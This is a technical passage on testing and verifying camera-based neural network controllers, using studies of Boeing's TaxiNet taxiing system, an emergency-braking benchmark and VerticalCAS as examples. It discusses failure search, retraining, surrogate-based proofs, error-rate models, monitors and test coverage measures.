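The blur result is useful for failure search because it shows that an image disturbance can make a real robot fail at a task it otherwise does reliably, though the robot's cameras might never record that much blur. To check a failure found by AST, a tester could similarly apply the same disturbances to a live camera, at low speed and with a person ready to take over.

### Finding the cause

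When a controller's network estimates position, a tester can separate perception failures from control failures by replacing the estimate with the true value and repeating the run. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with their depth-sensor controller on the hard course, where 4 of 8 real runs had failed. None of the 8 runs with the true obstacle positions failed, so the fault was in perception.

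The tester can then remove the disturbances that aren't necessary for the failure. Delta debugging, a standard method for this, removes part of the sequence, such as the first half, and replays the rest. If the vehicle still fails, the method discards that part. Otherwise, it restores the part and tries another, moving on to smaller and smaller pieces. The result is a short sequence in which the failure depends on every remaining piece.

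Under the usual AST model, "no disturbance" is the most likely choice at every step, so removing a disturbance also raises the log-likelihood of the failure, provided the failure still occurs. If many disturbances can be removed this way, the search was far from finding the most likely failure.

Flaky simulators make it harder to tell which pieces of a failing sequence can be removed. Suppose the original failure occurs in 60% of replays and the tester removes a piece that makes no difference. A single replay has a 40% chance of ending safely, which would lead the tester to keep the piece wrongly. Five replays have only a 1% chance of all ending safely. But if the tester accepts any failure in five replays, a shortened sequence that fails only 10% of the time has a 41% chance of being accepted as equivalent. The tester should therefore decide in advance how often the shortened sequence has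 to fail.

When a search returns hundreds of failures, grouping them saves work because many will have the same cause. Useful features for grouping them include the time of day, the vehicle's location and its behaviour just before the failure. In the robot-arm trials, blur and darkness made the robot fail in different ways. With moderate blur, the gripper opened and closed 4 to 13 times per run as it repeatedly tried to grasp the object. With stronger blur, the gripper never opened more than a millimetre. In the dimmed room, the arm hardly approached the objects.

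A group of similar failures suggests a cause, which the tester can check by changing only that factor. Julian and colleagues did this by moving the starting point so that the aircraft crossed the centreline at a dash instead of a gap.

### The VerifAI study of Boeing's taxiing system

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) covers the whole process from search to repair. The team used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, to test Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, in the X-Plane flight simulator. In TaxiNet, a handwritten controller steers the aircraft using the network's estimates.

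Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many test runs started further away, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

They searched six scene parameters:

- *Starting position*, with two parameters: up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres along the runway.
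- *Heading*: up to 30 degrees to either side.
- *Time of day*: from 6 am to 6 pm.
- *Clouds*: six types, from clear to stormy.
- *Rain*: none in two thirds of runs, and otherwise at 25% to 100% of the simulator's maximum.

They had also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it had a negligible effect.

Boeing didn't tell the researchers which images it had used to train TaxiNet, so they couldn't guess its weaknesses from gaps in the training data. They later trained their own copy, repeated the experiments and found qualitatively the same results. The figures here come from that copy.

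Random sampling was enough to find failures. Of more than 4,000 runs, only 55.2% met the requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Fremont and colleagues plotted performance against each parameter to look for causes and found three problems.

The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, which the researchers attribute to dim light. It also veered off the runway in runs that started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured the centreline and the edge markings.

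The third problem was that performance fluctuated on clear afternoons, and at 2 pm it was better under dark clouds than in sunshine. Brightness alone couldn't be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in them shortly after noon and moved across the frame during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

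They tested this explanation by running the same clear-sky scenes with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared when they turned the shadows off. Nothing else in the scene had changed, so this is strong evidence that the shadow caused them.

They also reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates caused all the failures, not the steering controller.

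### What retraining fixed

The researchers first trained new networks from scratch with the same number of images as before, choosing the images in three ways. They then trained the first of these networks further with 20% more images, again chosen in three ways.

| Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes from the search range | 82% | 3.9% |
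| New set, scenes spread evenly over that range | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, extra scenes near the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more random scenes | 85% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from a learned failure distribution | 82% | not reported |
| Random set plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not reported |

Most of the improvement came from a more varied training set, without any focus on the failures. The random set alone removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The controller trained on the evenly spread set met the requirement about as often as the one trained on the random set, since a difference of one percentage point is within chance for about 4,000 runs. But the evenly spread set reduced runway departures much further, from 3.9% to 0.6%.

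Neither training set fixed the problem at the intersection. The network trained on extra scenes from there improved performance nearby. With it, the aircraft rarely left the runway completely, but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, this network did worse than the other two new ones. With a fixed number of images, every extra one from the intersection replaces one from somewhere else. The researchers suggest a larger training set might help.

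That can't explain the last row, where the intersection images were additional. Further training on them reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%, while the same number of random images raised it to 85%. The intersection images may have shifted the network too far towards an unusual part of the runway. However, the study reports only one trained network for each method, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

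All of these images came from X-Plane, as did the tests, so the improvement might not carry over to a real runway.

### Repairing the images instead

A tester can also leave the controller unchanged and clean up its images. Fang and colleagues put a second neural network between the cameras and their robot controller, and trained it to turn artificially corrupted images back into the originals. Across the two tasks, this network raised the robot's success from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40 under motion blur, and from 0 to 33 of 40 in the dimmed room. With unaltered images, the robot still succeeded every time.

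The dimmed room is a harder test than the blur because the network had trained only on artificial darkness, while the blur came from the same software that had produced its training images. On images with artificial video compression, the network improved the match to the original by 4.5 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, but on real compressed video of similar quality it gained less than 1 decibel. This smaller gain did little harm because the real compression was mild at the controller's image size, but it shows that a repair learned from artificial corruptions may do little for real ones.

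The restoration network is also a new part of the system that can fail, so the tested system should include it. A new search can then look for disturbances that the network makes worse.

### Retesting the repaired controller

The obvious way to check a repair is to replay the failures that prompted it. If any of them still occurs, the repair hasn't worked, but the disappearance of them all is much weaker evidence that it has.

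A failure found by AST can depend closely on the particular controller tested. In the three-step example, the controller halves the aircraft's offset at each step. If retraining made it remove 51% instead, "mild, strong" would end at 4.98 metres, just inside the limit, and would no longer be a failure. But the controller would barely have improved. "Strong, strong" would still cause a failure, and if pushes could vary in size, a strong push only 2 centimetres larger would bring the original failure back.

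A slightly different first command can also mistime the old disturbances, and pixel patterns from a solver depend on the network's exact weights. Almost any retraining could therefore break the old sequence, even if the underlying weakness remained. The learner in the ship study became much less effective in this way when the software changed.

Replaying old failures also can't show whether a repair has made the network worse elsewhere. If Fremont and colleagues had retested only the runs near the intersection, the network trained with extra scenes there would have looked like a clear success. They tested the whole range again and found that it had become less accurate over the rest of the runway. If the training set includes images from the known failures, the network may also have learned those images without learning to handle similar ones.

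A better retest has four parts:

1. Replay the known failures, including some whose images the tester kept out of the training set.
2. Run the old and new controllers from the same random sample of starting conditions, covering the full range. This shows whether the repair has caused new failures.
3. Run a fresh search against the new controller, with the same disturbances and at least the same budget. A learner has to train again, and a solver has to compute new patterns.
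4. Start a few additional searches from the old failures, in case a small change to the disturbances makes them work again.

If the fresh search finds a failure, its log-likelihood shows whether failures now require less likely disturbances than before. If it finds nothing, the tester should repeat the search with different random seeds, because it may have missed a failure.

Fremont and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to run such a search on the network trained with random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, the method chose 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway and another 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 metres. The intersection was still the main weakness, even though the overall success rate had risen from 55% to 82%. Their best network still failed to meet the requirement in 14% of runs, which they acknowledge is too many for a safety-critical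 system. They suggest repeating the cycle of search, diagnosis and retraining.

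## Proofs that use a model of the camera

A search checks only the image sequences it tries, however long it runs. A proof could cover every possible sequence if there were an exact formula for the next camera image. There is none, so some researchers replace the camera with a surrogate, a neural network that computes an image from the vehicle's state. They can then prove that the vehicle stays safe for every image the surrogate can produce. Whether the result applies to a real camera depends on how well the surrogate's images match real ones.

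### Four steps from images to a proof

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* introduced this method for the taxiing aircraft. Its surrogate takes four numbers: the crosstrack error, the heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The proof has four steps:

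1. *Join the networks.* The surrogate outputs an image and the controller takes one in, so together they form a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command. The verification tool then has to cover ranges of four numbers instead of 128 pixels.
2. *Divide the states into cells.* Each cell is a small rectangle of positions and headings.
3. *Bound the commands.* For each cell, the tool finds the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values.
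4. *Propagate the cells.* The equations of motion give a rectangle containing every state the aircraft could reach from the cell in one step. Every cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as reachable.

The equations of motion are

new p = p + v × Δt × sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) × Δt × tan φ

where p is the crosstrack error, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the time step.

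In one example cell, the aircraft is 2.00 to 2.17 metres from the centreline and points 2.00 to 2.47 degrees away from it. If the steering angle for this cell is between 1.5 and 3 degrees back towards the centreline, then one second later the aircraft is 2.17 to 2.39 metres out, and its heading is between 1 degree towards the centreline and 1 degree away from it. These ranges form a rectangle that overlaps between 10 and 18 cells, if all cells are the same size.

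To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the method marks every cell outside the runway as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The aircraft is safe if it starts in an unmarked cell. The result is inconclusive if it starts in a marked cell, because the rectangles also include states that the aircraft can't reach.

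To prove that the aircraft approaches the centreline, the method starts with all the cells in a starting region and repeatedly computes which cells the aircraft can reach from them. Once this set of cells stops changing, the aircraft can never leave it.

### The taxiing proof

The researchers collected 10,000 images along one 200-metre stretch of runway in the X-Plane simulator, at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees from its direction. They processed the images the same way as in the AST study.

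The surrogate is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The first generator had a type of layer that most verification tools can't handle, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy its output.

They also tried training a simple generator directly against the discriminator. Almost all of its images were from the gaps between centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images with a dash in view. In a simulation from nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with images from the generator they chose and with true images.

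The proof divided position and heading into 128 ranges each, making 16,384 cells. It guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within 10 metres of the centreline if the heading error is reasonably small. The starting cells on the runway where the proof is inconclusive are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The researchers think the aircraft probably doesn't have enough time to turn back from there.

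The proof shows that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there indefinitely. An AST run, by contrast, covers only about 40 seconds.

The researchers trained the generator with latent values from −1 to 1, but found from early verification results that it often produced flawed images near those limits. They then restricted both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. Leaving out flawed images is reasonable, but narrowing the range after seeing the results could also remove realistic images on which the controller fails.

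They checked for this with a recall metric. For each training image, a solver finds the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. Restricting the latent variables did not reduce recall significantly.

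High recall doesn't guarantee that the controller reacts to the real image as it does to the generated one. The weakest disturbances with which AST made the aircraft leave the taxiway changed each pixel by at most 0.028, a distance of at most 0.32. Akinwande and colleagues later compared this generator's images, with both latent variables set to zero, with the true ones and found a typical difference of 0.041 per pixel, or a distance of 0.46. Errors of this size could change how the controller reacts, although adjusting the latent variables would reduce them and, unlike AST's disturbances, they aren't designed to mislead the controller.

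The recall metric also covers only conditions in the training images. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

### Why AST found failures on the same task

The proof and the AST study gave opposite results for what seems to be the same network. The paper containing the proof cites the AST study for its controller, and both use the same aircraft, runway and image size. The tests differ in several other ways.

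| | AST study | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Any within a set limit of the current X-Plane image | Any that the generator can produce for the current state |
| Control law | Rudder = 0.015 × position + 0.008 × heading | Steering angle = −0.74 × position − 0.44 × heading |
| Aircraft motion | X-Plane flight simulator | Two equations |
| Starting states | Near the centreline for tree search, varied for deep Q-learning | Every cell |

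The control laws are similar. The numbers in the proof are about 50 times as large because a steering angle in degrees replaces the rudder command, and the minus signs presumably reflect a different sign convention. One degree of heading error has the same effect as 0.53 metres of crosstrack error in the AST study and 0.59 metres in the proof.

The difference in motion could matter more, because the two equations ignore tyre slip and steering delay, both of which could affect how far the aircraft swings past the centreline. Some of AST's failures depended on such swings.

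The images differ most. With two latent variables, the generator's images for one state form a curved surface in the 128-dimensional pixel space. AST's disturbed images fill a 128-dimensional box around a single image, and almost all of them lie off that surface. If the network, control law and motion were the same in the proof and in AST, every AST failure that started in a verified cell would have to include at least one image that the generator can't produce.

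The proof lets the latent variables change freely at every step, so it covers any order of dashes and gaps the generator can produce, including sequences that AST did not test.

### Keeping the bounds tight

A safe controller can have many inconclusive cells, because the calculated ranges can grow even when the real ones shrink. Suppose a vehicle is between 1 and 2 metres from the centreline, and its controller halves that distance at each step. After one step, the vehicle is between 0.5 and 1 metre away.

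The four-step method calculates the range of corrections separately, which gives 0.5 to 1 metre. It then allows any correction with any offset, so the possible results range from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 metres. After a second step, the calculated range is −0.75 to 1.5 metres, while the real one is 0.25 to 0.5. Smaller cells reduce this error but require more computing.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) addressed the problem in two ways. They combined the joined network with the equations of motion in a single calculation, so that each offset stays paired with its own correction. They also unrolled several steps of the closed loop into one larger network, so that the calculation doesn't round the result outwards after every step.

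### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a benchmark in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and another uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. The benchmark divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

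In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published a procedure that tries cheaper methods first:

1. Simulate thousands of random starting states and latent values in each cell. If any run ends in a collision, the cell counts as falsified.
2. Calculate forward bounds for the remaining cells, much as in the taxiing proof.
3. Tighten the bounds and split the cells that are still open into smaller ones.
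4. Unroll several steps for any cells that remain.
5. Work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. If the car can't be in any of those states at some intermediate step, the cell is safe.

| Images | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
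| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but one of the 3,868 greyscale cells that the earlier method left unresolved turned out to be safe. The earlier bounds had been too loose to prove it. Resolving all 3,868 took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, or 16 minutes per cell on average. The backward calculation settled 3,774 of the 6,536 verified cells, and unrolling settled only three.

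Random sampling found most of the failing runs, but many were easy to find. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking decelerates the car at 7.9 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes about 57 metres. By the same calculation, about 3,300 cells contain starting states from which no controller could stop in time, so only around 150 of the falsified cells can be due to the perception and braking networks. Sampling might do much worse on a system that fails only on an unusual sequence of images.

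The greyscale proof covers very little variation in the images. The benchmark restricts each of the generator's four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01. If training drew the latent values from −1 to 1 or from a standard normal distribution, at most one random draw in 100 million would have all four values in that range.

The generated images are also poor copies of the simulator's, scoring 0.45 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1. Their overall brightness is about right, but they lack much of the scene's structure. The score could understate the generator's quality, because its training images are not public and may have shown a different scene.

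For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a new surrogate that scores 0.82. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so it is clear which conditions the proof covers. The sun's height can change at every step. A proof still holds for a steady sun, since that is one of the cases covered, but a collision found this way may depend on physically impossible changes in the sun's height, so a tester should replay it with the sun fixed.

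The procedure has resolved just over 80% of the colour cells, and it has not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 that remain. The researchers estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

They also replaced the benchmark's distance-estimating network with one that is easier to verify. In a comparison limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the replacement's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the larger network, so the colour proof applies to a less accurate controller.

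The surrogates' training and test images all came from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate isn't formally guaranteed to match the camera it replaces. They also don't rule out rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

### Modelling perception by its error rates

Another approach avoids images by replacing both the camera and the network with a table of error rates, like the one Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for Boeing's TaxiNet. The table's size depends on how many different estimates the network can give, so the approach works for networks far too large for a solver.

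Păsăreanu and colleagues combined their table with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain. Its states are the table's ranges of position and heading, plus failure states for leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

The published numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The network estimates the following:

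| | Centred or straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Heading | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |

The controller steers straight if both estimates are correct. It also does so if they cancel out, for example if the aircraft seems to be right of the centreline but turned left. The total probability of steering straight is

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614.

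The aircraft turns right by mistake with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. After a mistaken right turn, it is right of the centreline and pointing right. A second right turn, which has a probability of 0.037, would take it past the heading limit. The chance of failing within two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. The program PRISM repeats this calculation for every possible path, and takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

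These probabilities also depend on the crude motion model, in which one mistaken turn from the centreline moves the aircraft a whole range sideways and changes its heading range at the same time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a check that uses the network's internal values to reject images the network is likely to misclassify. About 82% of the images passed. On those images, the network classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 66% of the time, up from 62%. By the calculation above, the chance of a mistaken turn from the centreline falls from 39% to 32%.

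When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The model treats these attempts as independent, so five failures in a row have a probability of about 0.02%. The real system would probably abort more often, because images taken moments apart are similar.

Watson and colleagues measured separate error rates for bright and dark images and extended the method to changing light. They summarize each 20-step stretch of bright or dark taxiing as a matrix of the probabilities of reaching each end state, including failure, from each starting state. Multiplying the matrices gives the probabilities for any order of bright and dark stretches. Calculating the TaxiNet matrices took 80 seconds, and they can be reused.

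The starting state has a large effect. In bright light throughout, the highest chance of failure rises from 3% to 21.5% if the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the far right, instead of on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

They also derived a bound for cases where the order of light and dark is unknown. If the chance of failure in any stretch is at most ε, the chance over k stretches is at most

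1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 0.02 and ten stretches, this is 18%. The rule requires that, if the aircraft has not failed, its possible states after each stretch still meet the condition assumed at the start.

### Which mistakes the vehicle can tolerate

Analysts can also leave perception out of the proof and work out which estimates would keep the vehicle safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, dividing position and heading into three ranges each. If the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. Only one of them is correct, but all three make the controller turn left. Boeing is using such results to help define requirements for the network.

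The same calculation produces a monitor that checks the network's estimates during taxiing and aborts at the first unsafe one. In the model, this keeps the aircraft safe no matter how inaccurate the network is. The monitor has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading the aircraft can reach from its known starting state. In effect, it tracks the aircraft's position from its past commands and blocks any command that would cause a failure. On a real aircraft, small steering errors would add up, and the tracked position would drift from the true one.

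The monitor is also likely to abort long runs. At the measured error rates, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly if the network is more accurate.

### When to prove and when to search

Proof is the better choice when the vehicle has only a few state variables, its motion follows known equations and the tester has the network's weights. It can cover every starting state in a region, which no search can do. Search works better for large networks, controllers with memory and detailed simulators. It is also more useful early in development, because a single failure can reveal a fault long before a proof is feasible.

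If a tester has many labelled recordings and needs a failure probability, a Markov chain is the quickest option.

A tester can also combine proof and search. Sampling can remove the cells with obvious failures before the tester spends hours on proofs, as in the braking study. The tester can then run AST in the full simulator from states proved safe. Any failure shows that the proof's model leaves something out.

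To find out what is missing, the tester can use the recall calculation on the images from the failure. If they are far from anything the generator can produce, the tester has to decide whether a real camera could record them. If it could, the generator needs more varied training images. If every image has a close match, the tester can then compare the controller's commands for each image and its match. Similar commands would suggest that the equations of motion are at fault.

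For the taxiing aircraft, worn or faded edge lines would be an obvious condition to add, because AST's failure darkened those lines.

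## What can be claimed about coverage

Julian and colleagues' tree search found a failure when it could change each pixel by up to 0.028, but none when the limit was 0.027. There may be no sequence of changes within the lower limit that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. It is also quite possible that the search missed one, because it missed a better failure in all three tests with longer lists of disturbances. The aircraft also started near the centreline, so the result at 0.027 doesn't apply to one that starts 5 metres to one side.

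### Why a clean search gives no failure probability

A clean search can't prove that failures are absent, as Lee and colleagues note, and it doesn't give a failure probability either.

A search that makes 5,000 runs without a failure doesn't show that failures are rare in use, because the search chooses its runs and doesn't sample conditions in the proportions the aircraft would meet. If pushes to the left came closest to failure early on, nearly all the runs may have tested pushes to the left. Suppose that in one real taxi out of a hundred, a puddle on the right reflects the sun and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This would happen about 50 times in 5,000 random taxis, but the search might never test it.

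A tester can at least measure how well the search finds failures that are known to exist. One way is to weaken the controller deliberately, for example by adding an error to its position estimate on one stretch of the taxiway, and run the search with several random seeds. If the search finds the planted failure in nine runs out of ten, a clean result on the unmodified controller is stronger evidence than if the search finds it in only two. But the planted failure may be easier to find than a real one, so the success rate can't be taken as the probability of finding a real failure.

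The taxiing study gives similar evidence, because the search found a 26-step failure at a disturbance strength of 0.028. It found no failure at 0.027, and that result is more believable because the search could find a long failure at almost the same strength. However, the study reports only one result for each setting.

### What clean random runs show

Random runs do give a probability. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

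(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded.) If the true failure rate were above this limit, at least 95% of such sets of runs would contain a failure.

The taxiing study's 400 preliminary runs, which used unaltered images, had no failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.75% per run. An aircraft with that failure rate would have about a 53% chance of leaving the taxiway at least once in 100 taxis, so the runs do not rule out a very poor controller. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 runs without a failure, which would take 69 days at 20 seconds per run.

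A single failure doesn't make the runs worthless, but it raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.2% for 400 runs.

The formula depends on three assumptions, and testers can break each of them without noticing.

The first is independence. The 400 runs had independent starting positions and times of day, but they all used one runway in one simulator, so they give a sample of only one runway.

The 0.75% limit also assumes that the runs follow the conditions of real use. Julian and colleagues chose times between 9 am and 3 pm, which would have excluded the early mornings when Boeing's TaxiNet consistently failed. They also made 100 runs in each of four cloud conditions, so the limit applies to an equal mix of the four. For any single condition, 100 runs without a failure give a limit of only 3%. If one condition prevailed 60% of the time at some airport, all the undetected failures could occur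 in that condition, and the overall limit would be about 1.8%.

The third is that the system stays the same, so the count starts again from zero after retraining. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If the true failure rate is 0.75%, a set of 400 runs has a 5% chance of being clean. A team that retrains ten times without any real improvement, and runs a new set each time, has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean set. Reporting only that set would be misleading.

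### Grids over operating conditions

The failure rate over all runs can be low even when the runs barely tested some condition. Coverage measures help reveal such gaps by quantifying how much of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, the tests have covered.

The simplest way to measure coverage is with a grid. The tester divides each condition into ranges and counts the combinations that contain at least one run. For the taxiing aircraft, four cloud conditions, six hours of the day, ten bands of starting position and ten bands of heading give 2,400 combinations. The 400 runs can't cover more than 17% of them, and random runs would cover about 15% on average because some would fall in the same combination.

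Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied a grid to VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its full state has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they pass and the previous advice. Their bins give 55,296,000 combinations, which they reduced in two steps:

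1. They left out the previous advice and fixed the other aircraft in level flight. This left 192,000 combinations.
2. They removed combinations that they judged unable to lead to a conflict, which left 76,416. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute can change its height by about 530 feet in ten seconds. If the height difference is 1,000 feet with ten seconds left, it can't come within the 100 feet that counts as a conflict.

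The researchers then checked 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier simulations, which weren't designed to cover the grid. These states covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%, and 2,001 of the 76,416, or 2.6%. Each of the 6,455 had about 300 recorded states on average and the rest had none, so a large number of tests is poor evidence of coverage. The researchers' program lists every missing combination so that a tester can simulate it next.

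Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. The height rule is cautious, at least for a level-flying intruder, because it allows for the fastest possible climb or descent. The other rule in the second step is less cautious because it removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as one where the tested aircraft is below the other and descending. A faulty network could advise the pilot to climb in that encounter, and a tester would need the removed combinations to find the mistake. The first step is a bigger limitation because it removes intruders that climb or descend, so even full coverage of the remaining grid would not show how the network handles them.

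Even a covered combination has had very little testing. By the formula above, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Showing that each of the 76,416 combinations fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 clean runs per combination, or about 23 million in total. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because it shows that a region was tested, not that the system behaves correctly there.

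A grid gives a rare combination of conditions the same weight as a common one. This is useful for finding neglected conditions but wrong for estimating the failure rate, so a tester also needs runs sampled at random from the operating conditions.

### Pairs of conditions

Because full grids grow quickly, testers often settle for covering every pair of values. In the taxiing grid, every cloud condition would then appear at least once with every hour, every hour with every heading band, and so on. A well-chosen set of 100 runs can cover all 324 such pairs, while the full grid takes 2,400 runs.

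Testing pairs of conditions is a sensible minimum, because a test that varies one condition at a time misses failures that need two. TaxiNet's shadow problem, for example, needed both a clear sky and an afternoon sun. Its problems with dim mornings and the runway intersection each involved a single condition, so a pairwise test could have sampled the conditions for all three problems.

The pairwise test could still have missed failures. The intersection problem affected starting positions along roughly 150 metres of a 2,000-metre range. If a tester divided that range into four bins of 500 metres, a run could cover a bin containing the problem but start at a position that doesn't trigger it. The test can also miss a failure that requires three particular values, because 100 runs can include at most 100 of the 240 combinations of cloud, hour and heading.

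### How evenly the tests fill the space

Two mathematical measures avoid bins by looking at the gaps between tests.

*Dispersion* is the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. *Discrepancy* is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space, taken over all regions of a simple shape, such as intervals or boxes.

Suppose the only condition is the height of the sun, scaled from 0 to 1, and a tester has five runs.

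| Sun heights tested | Dispersion | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the second row, no test is within 0.4 of the lowest sun. All five tests lie in an interval that spans a fifth of the range, so the discrepancy is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Dispersion is more useful than discrepancy for finding neglected conditions because it measures the largest gap between samples. Discrepancy suits samples meant to represent the whole space evenly. An efficient failure search concentrates on dangerous regions, so it will score badly on discrepancy even when nothing is wrong with the search.

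Both measures depend on how each condition is scaled. A tester has to decide how many degrees of heading count as much as a metre of position, and a different choice can turn a small gap into a large one. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Placing a test within 0.05 of every point along each axis takes 10 runs for one condition, a million for six, and 10⁴⁰ for a separate disturbance at each of 40 steps.

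Other geometric measures also have defects. Stefani and colleagues point out that a boundary drawn around all the tests (the convex hull) includes any empty areas inside it as if they were covered. The total volume of spheres drawn around each test depends heavily on the chosen radius, and can give a coverage above 100%.

### Neuron coverage

Developers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run. This doesn't work for a neural network, because practically every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

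In the original experiments, neuron coverage distinguished between sets of inputs better than code coverage did, and using it as a goal made generated inputs more diverse. Neither result shows that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

Neuron coverage is also a doubtful measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. If one image activates half of the taxiing network's 32 ReLUs and a second activates the other half, neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is 100%. Those two images leave nearly all combinations of active and inactive ReLUs untested, and the network's output also depends on how strongly each ReLU responds.

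Several studies have tested whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared each test set's coverage with its share of adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network. None of the five coverage measures in its main study had even a moderate positive correlation with that share.

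The study also tested a stricter measure, Sign-Sign Coverage, in a smaller experiment. The measure adapts a rule for testing aviation software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images, sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images, the ones that exposed a fault (correlation −0.54).

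*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults found, using neuron coverage, four refinements of it, and two measures of how much an input differs from the training data. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison between tests generated to raise coverage and tests generated from the network's gradients. It confirmed that the coverage-driven method was less effective. But retraining networks on gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. Coverage may therefore help a tester find a different kind of defect, even if a high score is poor evidence that few defects remain.

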